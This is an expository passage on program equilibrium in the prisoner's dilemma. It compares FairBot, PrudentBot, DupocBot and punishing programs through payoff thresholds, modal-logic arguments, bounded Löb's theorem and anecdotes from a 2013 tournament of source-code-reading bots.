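The shares start to matter if PrudentBot is unavailable, for instance because the player cannot write a working version with a limit on proof length. CooperateBot is never better than FairBot, which gets the same payoffs from CooperateBot and FairBot and 1 point more from DefectBot. That leaves FairBot and DefectBot, and FairBot scores higher if and only if

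f(R - P) > c(T - R).

The left side of the inequality is what FairBot gains by cooperating with other FairBots, and the right side is what it gives up by not exploiting CooperateBots. With the standard payoffs, the condition is 2f > c. It holds in population B, where 2f = 1.0 and c = 0.2, but fails in population A, where 2f = 0.4 and c = 0.5. If 2f = c, the two programs have the same expected score.

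DefectBot's share of the population does not affect this comparison because both programs score P against DefectBot. FairBot is the better choice if FairBots make up more than (T - R)/(T - P), here one third, of the opponents that are not DefectBots. This threshold is the same whether DefectBots are 1% or 90% of the population, though at 90% the choice makes little difference to the score.

Raising T makes exploitation more attractive and moves the threshold. The next table varies T while keeping R = 2, P = 0 and S = -1. FairBot never receives T, so its score stays at 1.4 in both populations.

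| T | T - R | FairBot beats DefectBot if | DefectBot's score in A | DefectBot's score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | f > 0.25c | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | f > 0.5c | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2 | f > c | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3 | f > 1.5c | 2.5 | 1.0 |

FairBot scores higher than DefectBot until T reaches 2.8 in population A and 7 in population B. PrudentBot scores highest at every value of T, and its lead over FairBot grows as T rises.

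The threshold also depends on the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With Critch's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gap is 1, so FairBot needs f > c. With Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the gap is 2 and exploitation still gains 1, so the condition is 2f > c, the same as with the standard payoffs.

A player who is unsure of the shares c, d and f can use their expected values, because each program's score is a weighted sum of the shares. If populations A and B seem equally likely, the expected shares are c = 0.35, d = 0.3 and f = 0.35, so FairBot is the better choice, scoring 1.4 to DefectBot's 1.05. A player who learned the population before choosing would submit DefectBot in A for 1.5 and FairBot in B for 1.4. This averages 1.45, which is 0.05 more than submitting FairBot without that information. Being able to submit PrudentBot would help more, since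 it averages 1.75 even when the player doesn't know the population.

### What the result assumes

PrudentBot's place at the top rests on five assumptions, most of which support a particular step of the proof.

- The population contains only CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. Against some other types, such as a program that defects against anyone who exploits CooperateBot, PrudentBot gets less than FairBot could.

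- Programs find every proof that exists. Critch points out that FairBot with a limit on proof length defects against CooperateBot if the limit is too short for even that simple proof. This mistake would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. But if the same short limit also stopped it from cooperating with other FairBots, it would lose 2 points in each of those matches and end up with DefectBot's score of 3c. PrudentBot has more to prove, and Oesterheld notes that the details of which proofs it searches matter more than they do for DupocBot.

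- Each program sees the other's full code. Step 3 needs this, because FairBot must prove something about its actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that receives only a belief about which program it faces. It can cooperate with a defector that it mistakes for a cooperator, so an opponent could get T from it and R would no longer be the limit.

- Reading code and searching for proofs are free. PrudentBot leads FairBot by c, so it would fall behind if its additional test cost more than c points per match.

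- The shares are fixed and do not depend on which program the player submits. Gauthier's case for constrained maximization has met a related objection. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, writes that the argument arguably applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. PrudentBot's player is in the same position, because the other programs' authors have already made their choices and do not revise them in response to the scores.

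## Opponents that judge how a program treats others

PrudentBot is a best choice against CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot partly because none of them checks how PrudentBot treats the other two. It can defect against CooperateBot and still get FairBot's cooperation. Other programs might check this, since any program that reads its opponent's code can also work out what that opponent would do to a third program.

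### No program is best against every population

Barasz and colleagues show that no program is best against every opponent. Their example is an opponent that recognises one program, X, by its code, defects against it, and cooperates with all others. X scores at most 0 against this opponent, while any other program that defects scores 3. If such opponents are common enough, X is a poor choice however well it does elsewhere.

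Suppose X is PrudentBot. Adding a comment to PrudentBot raises its score, because the opponent no longer recognises the code, so it cooperates. The opponent also cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the DefectBot test and the altered PrudentBot exploits it for 3 points. The two versions behave identically against CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, so if the new opponents make up a share s of the population, the version with the comment scores 3s more.

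Luca Anderlini and David Canning had published similar impossibility results in the early 1990s for Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) that can read each other's code.

Excluding opponents that compare text does not solve the problem. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. FairBot and PrudentBot act differently against CooperateBot, so this applies to them:

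- A program that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot and defect against PrudentBot. FairBot gets 2 from it and PrudentBot gets 0.
- A program that cooperates only if PA+2 proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot will do the reverse. FairBot gets 0 from it. PrudentBot gets 3, because this program also cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the DefectBot test.

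So neither FairBot nor PrudentBot is the better choice in every population, even if all the opponents are modal agents. Barasz and colleagues conclude that any useful standard of optimality cannot require a program to do at least as well as every rival against every opponent.

Reversing the construction can make any program the best choice, even a bad one. A commenter on LaVictoire's online post announcing the work described a population of servants, which recognise one favoured program by its code, cooperate with it and defect against everyone else. Suppose that CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot each make up 20% of the population and the other 40% are servants of CooperateBot. CooperateBot then scores 0.4 - 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4, while PrudentBot scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, FairBot 0.8 and DefectBot 0.6. In general, CooperateBot outscores PrudentBot here when twice the servants' share exceeds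 the combined share of CooperateBot and DefectBot.

A servant gains nothing from its loyalty if the favoured program defects, since the servant then gets -1. The obvious person to write a servant is someone with an interest in the favoured program's score, such as a player with two entries. In the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, an online report on a 2013 tournament between programs that read each other's code, one reader sketched a program that fails to finish its run against everyone except an entry it secretly helps. Another reader suspected that this was why the rules allowed only one entry per person.

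### TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot

Barasz and colleagues use three programs to illustrate the obstacles to optimality among modal agents. They do not calculate payoffs, but the payoffs below follow from their definitions.

| Opponent | CooperateBot gets | DefectBot gets | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets | Most that any program can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrollBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
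| JustBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| WaitFairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

TrollBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, which is close to the reverse of PrudentBot's test. TrollBot and PrudentBot therefore defect against each other, and both get 0. A program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot would get 3 points from the match with TrollBot, but lose 1 point every time it met a DefectBot.

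JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot follows the same rule, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent. JustBot's code names FairBot as a separate program, whereas FairBot's code refers to itself. A modal agent that gets JustBot's cooperation must cooperate with FairBot, and therefore with JustBot too, because modal agents cannot respond to this difference in code.

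A program that compares text can exploit JustBot. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates with the exact FairBot named in JustBot's code and defects against everything else. It gets 3 from JustBot, 1 more than PrudentBot does. If every FairBot in the population has that exact code, this program also matches PrudentBot's payoffs from CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, so it is the better choice, scoring 1 point more for each JustBot it meets. Against a FairBot with an added comment, it would get 0 instead of 2.

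Number K in the WaitFairBot series cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, so neither it nor any weaker system in the series can prove that this program cooperates with anyone. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so they defect against every WaitFairBot, which defects in return.

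A version of FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) would reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot number K, but not with number K+1. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot number K for large enough K. In the level-by-level calculation of Kripke semantics, WaitFairBot number K defects at levels 0 to K, as DefectBot does. An agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defecting by some level n. If K is greater than n, the agent settles on defecting against WaitFairBot before WaitFairBot could first cooperate, so WaitFairBot never finds the proof it needs.

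TrollBot and WaitFairBot both cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against PrudentBot, so CooperateBot is the better choice when enough opponents are of these two types. But PrudentBot earns the same payoff as FairBot against each of the three programs in the table, so none of them is a reason to choose FairBot over PrudentBot.

### Punishing programs

An opponent that does give such a reason must check how the program treats CooperateBot. A punishing program cooperates only with opponents that it can prove cooperate both with it and with CooperateBot:

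```
PunishingProgram(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PunishingProgram"
       and PA proves "opponent cooperates with CooperateBot":
        return C
    return D
```

FairBot gets R = 2 against the punishing program. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so FairBot provably passes the CooperateBot test. The punishing program's rule for FairBot then reduces to FairBot's own rule, so the two cooperate by the same proof as two FairBots.

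PrudentBot gets P = 0 against the punishing program. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and PA proves only true statements, so PA contains no proof that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot. The punishing program therefore defects. PrudentBot then finds no proof that the punishing program cooperates, since that statement is false, so PrudentBot defects too.

CooperateBot passes both tests and gets 2, while DefectBot fails both and gets 0. Two punishing programs cooperate with each other, because each provably cooperates with CooperateBot and the rest of the proof follows from Löb's theorem.

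Let v be the share of punishing programs, so that c + d + f + v = 1. The expected scores are:

- FairBot: cR + dP + fR + vR, or 2c + 2f + 2v
- PrudentBot: cT + dP + fR + vP, or 3c + 2f

FairBot therefore scores higher if and only if

v(R - P) > c(T - R).

The left side is what FairBot gains from the punishing programs' cooperation, and the right side is what PrudentBot gains by exploiting CooperateBots. With the standard payoffs, FairBot does better than PrudentBot when 2v > c. The two do equally well when there is one punishing program for every two CooperateBots. The condition for FairBot to beat DefectBot, 2f > c, has the same form because DefectBot loses FairBot's cooperation just as PrudentBot loses the punishing program's.

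With c = 0.3, the threshold is v = 0.15. In the next table, d is also 0.3, and FairBots and punishing programs make up the remaining 40% of the population.

| v | f | FairBot's score | PrudentBot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

FairBot's score stays at 1.4 because it gets 2 from both types. PrudentBot loses 0.02 points for every 1% of the population that changes from FairBots to punishing programs. Above v = 0.3, even CooperateBot, with 1.1, outscores PrudentBot. In the last row, PrudentBot does no better than DefectBot because only the CooperateBots still cooperate with it.

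The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs, whereas the earlier proof that PrudentBot is best against three types does not. If T were 5 instead of 3, exploiting a CooperateBot would gain 3 points and the condition would be v > 1.5c. With c = 0.3, v would have to exceed 0.45, but it can be at most 0.4 here, so PrudentBot would lead in every row.

No third program can outscore both FairBot and PrudentBot in this population. To get the punishing program's cooperation, a program must cooperate with CooperateBot, which limits it to 2 from each of them, the same as FairBot gets. A program that doesn't get the punishing program's cooperation scores at most 0 against it and at most 3 against CooperateBot, the same as PrudentBot. The player can therefore choose between FairBot and PrudentBot by estimating v and c.

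This limit assumes that every CooperateBot has the same code as the one the punishing program uses in its test. If some have different code, a programmer could add an exception to PrudentBot so that it cooperates with the tested version and exploits the others. The modified PrudentBot would get 2 from punishing programs and 3 from the other CooperateBots. To write the exception, the programmer would have to know which version the punishing program tests.

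### The entrant who announced a test in 2013

Before the 2013 tournament, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. The entrant acknowledged that somebody could write a selective defector against it, but said this would be "a bit tricky" because the source code was secret. The announcement ended by advising entrants to evaluate their submissions accordingly.

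Like a punishing program, the announced program gives 2 to FairBot and 0 to PrudentBot, so it has the same effect on the choice between them. It is easier to exploit, however, because it does not check how its opponent treats it. One commenter pointed to a modal agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. This agent cooperates with CooperateBot, so the announced program cooperates with it. But the announced program defects against PrudentBot, so the agent defects against the announced program and gets 3. A punishing program avoids this loss because it also requires proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

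According to a later comment, the entrant actually submitted a program that did the opposite, defecting only if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. Against this program, FairBot would get 0, while PrudentBot would defect and get 3. A player who believed the announcement and switched from PrudentBot to FairBot would have expected to gain 2 points in this match but would have lost 3.

An announcement without code gives other entrants little evidence about v, and the announcer may gain by misleading them. In this case, the false announcement encouraged entrants to be lenient with CooperateBot, and the submitted program penalised that leniency.

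### Who would write such a program, and whether it pays

Barasz and colleagues reply that such programs will not arise naturally. This is persuasive for TrollBot, since few people would want to reward cooperation with DefectBot. JustBot does not harm PrudentBot. However, Barasz and colleagues do not mention programs that check how an opponent treats CooperateBot, which arise for more ordinary reasons.

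A programmer who wants to cooperate conditionally might run the opponent's code to see what it does. Two programs that simulate each other can loop forever, but running the opponent against CooperateBot avoids this because CooperateBot doesn't run any code. The organiser's example of a valid entry for the 2013 tournament used this test and cooperated if the opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. The test was an easy way to find out whether an opponent ever cooperates, and its author need not have cared about exploitation. But because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, the example program defects against PrudentBot, just as a program designed to punish exploitation would.

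A commenter under LaVictoire's post extended this idea to a series of programs called pseudo tit-for-tat. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level runs its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move. Level 1 defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot also defects against level 1, so level 2 defects against PrudentBot, and so on. PrudentBot scores 0 against every level from 1 up, while FairBot scores 2.

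One respondent agreed that these opponents do penalise a program for playing correctly against others, but would still defect against all of them unless the higher levels were more common than CooperateBots, which the respondent thought occurred naturally. With the standard payoffs, FairBot overtakes PrudentBot at a lower threshold, when the higher levels are half as common as CooperateBots.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to defect against CooperateBot (level 0) but cooperate with every higher level. This gets 3 from level 0, -1 from level 1 and 2 from all the others, because the test runs used by level 2 and above show only cooperation. FairBot with these exceptions added would outscore the original FairBot if CooperateBots were more than three times as common as level 1 programs. It would outscore PrudentBot if programs above level 1 were, in total, more than half as common as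 level 1 programs. The player would need to know how many of each level to expect, which is much harder to guess than the total.

The 2013 tournament offers some evidence that simple tests of this kind occur. One entrant said that the programs his entry managed to exploit ran simple tests like the organiser's example. He had expected some of these, but not so many. Another entrant's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everything else. He said he had cooperated with CooperateBot hoping to trick certain other entries, and was irritated that three people had submitted it. These comments come from two participants in a field of 21, so they are a weak basis for estimating v elsewhere.

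A test of this kind can lower its owner's score. A punishing program scores the same as FairBot against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and other punishing programs, but it scores 0 against PrudentBot, while FairBot scores 2. If 10% of opponents are PrudentBots, adding the CooperateBot test to FairBot therefore lowers its average score by 0.2 points per match. PrudentBot's additional test, by contrast, gains it 1 point against every CooperateBot. The simpler test in the organiser's example can lower the score further, because it also lets an opponent that cooperates only with CooperateBot exploit the program.

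A punishing program gains no advantage over FairBot by deterring others from submitting PrudentBot. If a PrudentBot player switched to FairBot in response, the punishing program would get 2 from that player instead of 0, but FairBot would have got 2 from PrudentBot anyway. Players who submitted CooperateBot do gain, because they get 2 instead of -1 from every opponent that switches. Somebody with a stake in CooperateBot's score therefore has a reason to write a punishing program, as does somebody with moral reasons for punishing exploiters. A player who cares only about their own expected score does better with FairBot.

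The reply from Barasz and colleagues is therefore convincing if programs are common only when they score well. It is less convincing for a one-off contest, where programmers take shortcuts and cannot predict how those shortcuts will hurt their scores. Even then, FairBot becomes the better choice only when there are more than half as many such programs as CooperateBots.

### Weighting opponents by the simplicity of their code

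Barasz and colleagues wonder whether their reasoning about which opponents arise naturally could be formalised, and list a natural definition of optimality among modal agents as an open problem. A commenter under LaVictoire's post suggested approaching this by judging programs on their scores in an "average" population, where an opponent's probability depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest code that produces it. Servants and other programs that single out a long piece of code would then be rare, because they have to contain that code or a way to recognise it.

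A common form of this weighting halves a program's probability for every additional bit of code. FairBot would then beat PrudentBot only if the punishing program were less than one bit longer than CooperateBot. In any ordinary programming language, the punishing program is certain to be much longer, because it includes a search for proofs and a reference to CooperateBot. The weighting therefore favours exploiting CooperateBot.

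But FairBot also needs a proof search, so its share f would be tiny too. Nearly all the opponents would be CooperateBots, DefectBots and other very short programs. PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot against the original three types, 2f, would be close to zero. A weighting that removes the punishing programs therefore also removes most of the benefit of cooperating conditionally.

Weighting programs by code length also fits the 2013 entries badly. In Scheme, the language of that tournament, CooperateBot takes 15 characters and the organiser's example about 60. Even at one bit per character, the weighting would make the example about 35 trillion times rarer than CooperateBot, yet one entrant met more programs with simple tests than he had expected. DefectBot's code differs from CooperateBot's by a single letter, so the two should be about equally common, but people submitted three CooperateBots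 and no DefectBots, as a commenter on *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* noted.

A gentler weighting could reduce the mismatch, but the suggestion doesn't specify how quickly probability should fall with length, whether to count each text separately or combine texts that behave alike, or which programming language to use. Whether to combine texts matters because anyone can produce endless versions of CooperateBot by adding comments. The language matters because if it had a one-symbol command for the punishing program and a longer definition of CooperateBot, v could exceed c/2, and FairBot would score higher than PrudentBot.

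## Limited proof search and partly visible code

In practice, a program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. It may also have only partial information about its opponent, such as its type but not its exact code. Both limits hinder PrudentBot more than FairBot, because PrudentBot has more to prove and more types of opponent to tell apart.

### Proof budgets and bounded Löb

A program's proof budget, k, is the length of the longest proof it can search for. Critch measures this length in characters rather than lines, because even a three-line proof could be too long for any computer to store. DupocBot with budget k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* points out that even the simple fact that DefectBot defects can't be proved in 10 characters, though a billion characters (about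 200,000 pages) should be plenty.

The original Löb's theorem says nothing about length, and a proof of cooperation is useless to a program that stops before reaching it. Critch therefore proved a version for limited proofs, bounded Löb. Let S be the proof system, which is Peano arithmetic or an extension of it, and let p(k) be a statement about programs with budget k. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof in S of at most n characters". The theorem is:

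**If S proves that □p(k) → p(k) holds for all large k, where □ covers proofs of at most f(k) characters, then S proves p(k) for all large k.**

The length f(k) must grow fast enough with k to leave room for the steps below. For two DupocBots, p(k) is the statement that they both cooperate, and f(k) can equal k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate. S can prove this from their code, so the theorem applies, and they cooperate whenever k is large enough.

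The proof tracks length at every step. Let E(n) be the number of characters S needs to verify a given proof of n characters.

1. Choose a length g that is well above log k, but small enough that E(g) is well below f(k). Construct a sentence ψ(k) that says "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. S can confirm this in E(g) characters. Together, the proof and its confirmation establish p(k), in fewer than f(k) characters.
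3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. S has now shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove ψ(k) for all large k at once, in a fixed number of characters. Applying the result to one particular k adds only about log k characters, mostly to write k down. For large k, the total is less than g.
5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g characters, and p(k) follows.

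Critch expects E(n) to grow in proportion to n in a well-designed system. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker polynomial bound of degree 16 for their own system and showed that it is still enough. Neither paper gives a minimum k. If every constant factor were 1, the 16th power of log₂ k would stay below k only for budgets above roughly 3 × 10³² characters. That figure comes from a loose upper bound on the effort needed to check proofs, and the true minimum may be far smaller.

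The two programs do not need equal budgets. But a program's code must specify its budget, so if the opponent's budget is enormous, its code might be too long for even a statement about it to fit within k characters. Critch solves this by letting each program search a little further when its opponent's code is longer. He proves that any two such programs cooperate once both budgets pass a common threshold, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. PrudentBot does not satisfy this condition, because it also requires its opponent to pass the DefectBot test.

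Proof search can also be slow, because checking every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* notes that a program could instead check the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish almost immediately. The paper conjectures that two DupocBots can reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, but leaves this as an open problem.

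### Machine-checked outcomes

Hand-written arguments about these programs are easy to get wrong. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* defines DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and claims, as an easy example, that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. A proof that DIMCID defects would make "I cooperate" false, and an implication with a false condition is true. DIMCID would then prove the implication and defect. By bounded Löb, it defects against every opponent when its budget is large enough.

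Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. A reader has to trust only Lean, the logic library the proofs build on and ten definitions that the researchers added, not the models. About 96,000 lines prove that the system can confirm its own proofs using limited resources, which step 2 above requires. An earlier Lean library by A. M. Berns, ModalAgents, covers programs with unlimited proof search.

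Twelve programs can form 78 pairings, counting each program's match with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them. One of these is DupocBot against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping the symbols for cooperation and defection throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length, and the same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, and it scores 3. The other nine pairings all depend on an open question about the length of proofs, whose answer also determines what happens to PrudentBot.

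### A PrudentBot with the same budget as its opponents

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* asked whether a PrudentBot with limited proof search exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one that runs PrudentBot's usual two tests, each with a budget of k symbols. Both searches use the same system S, and the opponents also have budget k.

This version of PrudentBot still exploits CooperateBot, which fails the DefectBot test. DupocBot is harder to assess because it defects against DefectBot only because it searches every proof of up to k symbols and finds none showing that DefectBot cooperates. To pass DupocBot on the DefectBot test, PrudentBot has to prove in at most k symbols that this search fails.

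Such a proof may not fit within the search limit. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found the proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. In this case at least, proving that the search fails takes more symbols than the search allows.

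Whether S has a k-symbol proof that DupocBot defects against DefectBot depends on whether S can prove, within about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length k. If S contained a contradiction a little shorter than k, DupocBot could use it to prove that DefectBot cooperates, and would then cooperate itself. A k-symbol proof that DupocBot defects would therefore give, with a few added lines, a proof that no such contradiction exists. For each k, S can prove this by checking every possible proof up to that length, but the check is very long. Friedman and Pudlák showed that a proof for length n needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. If ε were one half, the minimum for n = 1,000,000 would be only 1,000 symbols, so their result doesn't rule out a proof within about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether one exists.

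| Opponent | PrudentBot's payoff if the proof does not fit | PrudentBot's payoff if it finds the proof it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| DupocBot | 0 | 2 |
| Its own copy | 0 | 2 |

If S has no consistency proof of about k symbols, PrudentBot and DupocBot defect against each other. A short consistency proof would remove this obstacle, but Duclaux and colleagues do not show that it would be enough for cooperation. When proof search is unlimited, PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1, which includes the consistency of PA as an axiom.

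Let f be the share of DupocBots. If the proof does not fit, this PrudentBot scores 3c against the three types, the same as DefectBot, so DupocBot scores higher whenever 2f exceeds c. In population B (c = 0.2, f = 0.5), PrudentBot's score falls from 1.6 to 0.6, below DupocBot's 1.4. In population A (c = 0.5, f = 0.2), PrudentBot still scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4.

Against opponents outside the three types, this PrudentBot can still do better than DefectBot. For example, if the proofs don't fit within the search limit, PrudentBot gets 3 from CupodBot, while DefectBot gets 0. CupodBot can easily prove that DefectBot defects, but to prove that PrudentBot defects, it would have to prove that one of PrudentBot's searches fails.

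### How many failures PrudentBot can afford

The same calculation applies when PrudentBot fails to recognise only some of the conditional cooperators. Let u be the fraction of them that end in mutual defection with PrudentBot but would cooperate with FairBot. PrudentBot gets R from the rest and P from these, so its expected score is

cT + dP + (1 - u)fR + ufP,

or 3c + 2(1 - u)f. FairBot still scores 2c + 2f. FairBot is therefore the better choice if and only if

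uf(R - P) > c(T - R),

which is 2uf > c with the standard payoffs. The next table keeps d at 0.3, so FairBot scores 1.4 in every row.

| c | f | PrudentBot's score at u = 0 | At u = 0.25 | At u = 1 | FairBot is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.50 | never |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.05 | u > 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.35 | 0.60 | u > 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 0.15 | u > 0.04 |

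When CooperateBots are rare, PrudentBot gains little from its extra test, and failing to recognise even a few conditional cooperators can cancel that gain. With 5% CooperateBots and 65% conditional cooperators, it has to recognise at least 96% of the conditional cooperators to do as well as FairBot.

The fraction u can also stand for a probability. In population B, a player who is unsure whether the equal-budget PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot should submit that PrudentBot only if they are at least 80% confident that it does.

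These failures add to PrudentBot's losses against punishing programs, which cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If punishing programs have share v, FairBot scores higher than PrudentBot when 2uf + 2v > c. For example, with c = 0.3, f = 0.35 and v = 0.05, PrudentBot scores 1.6 and FairBot 1.4 if PrudentBot recognises every FairBot. FairBot scores higher if PrudentBot fails to recognise more than about 29% of them.

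### A larger budget for the DefectBot test

PrudentBot could keep k as the budget for its cooperation test and use a much larger budget, K, for its DefectBot test. Duclaux and colleagues mention that a larger budget is the only replacement for the stronger system PA+1, but they work out only the equal-budget case. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* leaves the larger-budget case open too. The following argument indicates that the larger budget works, but it is a sketch and has no machine-checked version.

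1. S can prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot by listing every string of up to k symbols and confirming that none of them proves that DefectBot cooperates. The length of this check grows exponentially with k, but it is finite. Choose K large enough to hold it, and DupocBot passes the DefectBot test.
2. DupocBot must in turn prove, within only k symbols, that PrudentBot cooperates. It therefore needs a short proof that the DefectBot test succeeds. S cannot simply assume that it is consistent, but it can consider two cases. If DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails, the long check from step 1 exists and fits within K. If the search succeeds, S contains a contradiction of little more than k symbols. From a contradiction, S can prove anything, including that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and this proof also fits within K.
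3. The DefectBot test succeeds in both cases. This reasoning is the same for every k, so it takes only about log k symbols to apply it to one particular k. PrudentBot's rule for DupocBot then reduces to cooperating if it proves, within k symbols, that DupocBot cooperates. Bounded Löb gives mutual cooperation when k is large enough.

The same reasoning applies to two copies of this PrudentBot, since each defects against DefectBot as soon as its k-symbol search for cooperation fails. PrudentBot's code has to express K as a short formula, such as a power of 2 that depends on k, because K written out in full could have more digits than DupocBot's whole budget, and then no proof about PrudentBot would fit.

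With this change, PrudentBot again scores 3, 0 and 2 against CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot. But it takes longer to run, because a plain search through all strings of up to K symbols takes time exponential in K, and K is exponential in k. PrudentBot would need to complete that search to exploit CooperateBot, because it defects only after failing to find a proof. A programmer could shorten the search by having PrudentBot also look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and defect as soon as it finds one. This proof is short when the opponent is CooperateBot.

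The original difficulty returns when a DupocBot's budget is far above K, because PrudentBot may be unable to prove that such a long search fails. The failure fraction u then includes every DupocBot that would cooperate with the player's own DupocBot but has a budget too large for PrudentBot's test. A player who knows roughly what budgets to expect can choose K accordingly.

### Conditional cooperators that run their opponents

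Some conditional cooperators run their opponents instead of searching for proofs. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, for example, cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet with ε = 0.05, it takes 20 runs on average before one of them cooperates outright. Each earlier run in the chain of simulations then copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

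The program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so its average payoff from that match is -ε, and its expected score against the three types is 2c - εd + 2f. It needs no proof search of its own, and with ε = 0.05 and d = 0.3 it scores only 0.015 less than FairBot.

Oesterheld proves that four designs cooperate in every pairing, including with their own copies. They are FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, CIMCIC (which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates") and a PrudentBot with a loosened DefectBot test. Every pairing is also a program equilibrium. For FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot, the argument has three steps:

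1. If PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, whether it cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. So if PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC does not even need Löb's theorem here, because its condition follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code.

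The equilibrium result requires ε to be at most 2/3. A program that always defects gets 3ε on average from the ε-grounded FairBot, which exceeds the 2 points from mutual cooperation when ε is above 2/3. Oesterheld's payoffs are each 1 higher than the standard ones, but the limit is the same.

The loosened PrudentBot, which needs only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 - ε. (When θ equals 1 - ε, one of Oesterheld's propositions, as worded, implies defection, but its proof and his main theorem imply cooperation.) A player who does not know ε could set θ to 1/3, which works for every ε up to 2/3. This PrudentBot would still exploit CooperateBot, because CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot.

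Oesterheld mostly sets proof length aside, but his proof suggests that the open question about budgets doesn't arise when PrudentBot plays the ε-grounded FairBot. He notes that PA alone can prove how this FairBot treats DefectBot. The FairBot runs DefectBot and copies its defection, so PrudentBot has no failed search to verify. With the loosened test, even the equal-budget PrudentBot should therefore cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot when k is large enough. The failure fraction u could be high if the conditional cooperators search for proofs but low if they run their opponents.

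Other designs also combine randomness with limited proof search. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes a DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least 0.5 and the proof budget is large, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q - 1. With q = 0.95, each copy scores 1.9 on average.

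### Programs that receive only a belief about their opponent

Duclaux and colleagues also drop the assumption that programs see each other's exact code. In their model, each program receives a belief, which is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. The actual opponent determines the belief, but the program may not be able to tell from it which opponent it faces. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold called the program's caution.

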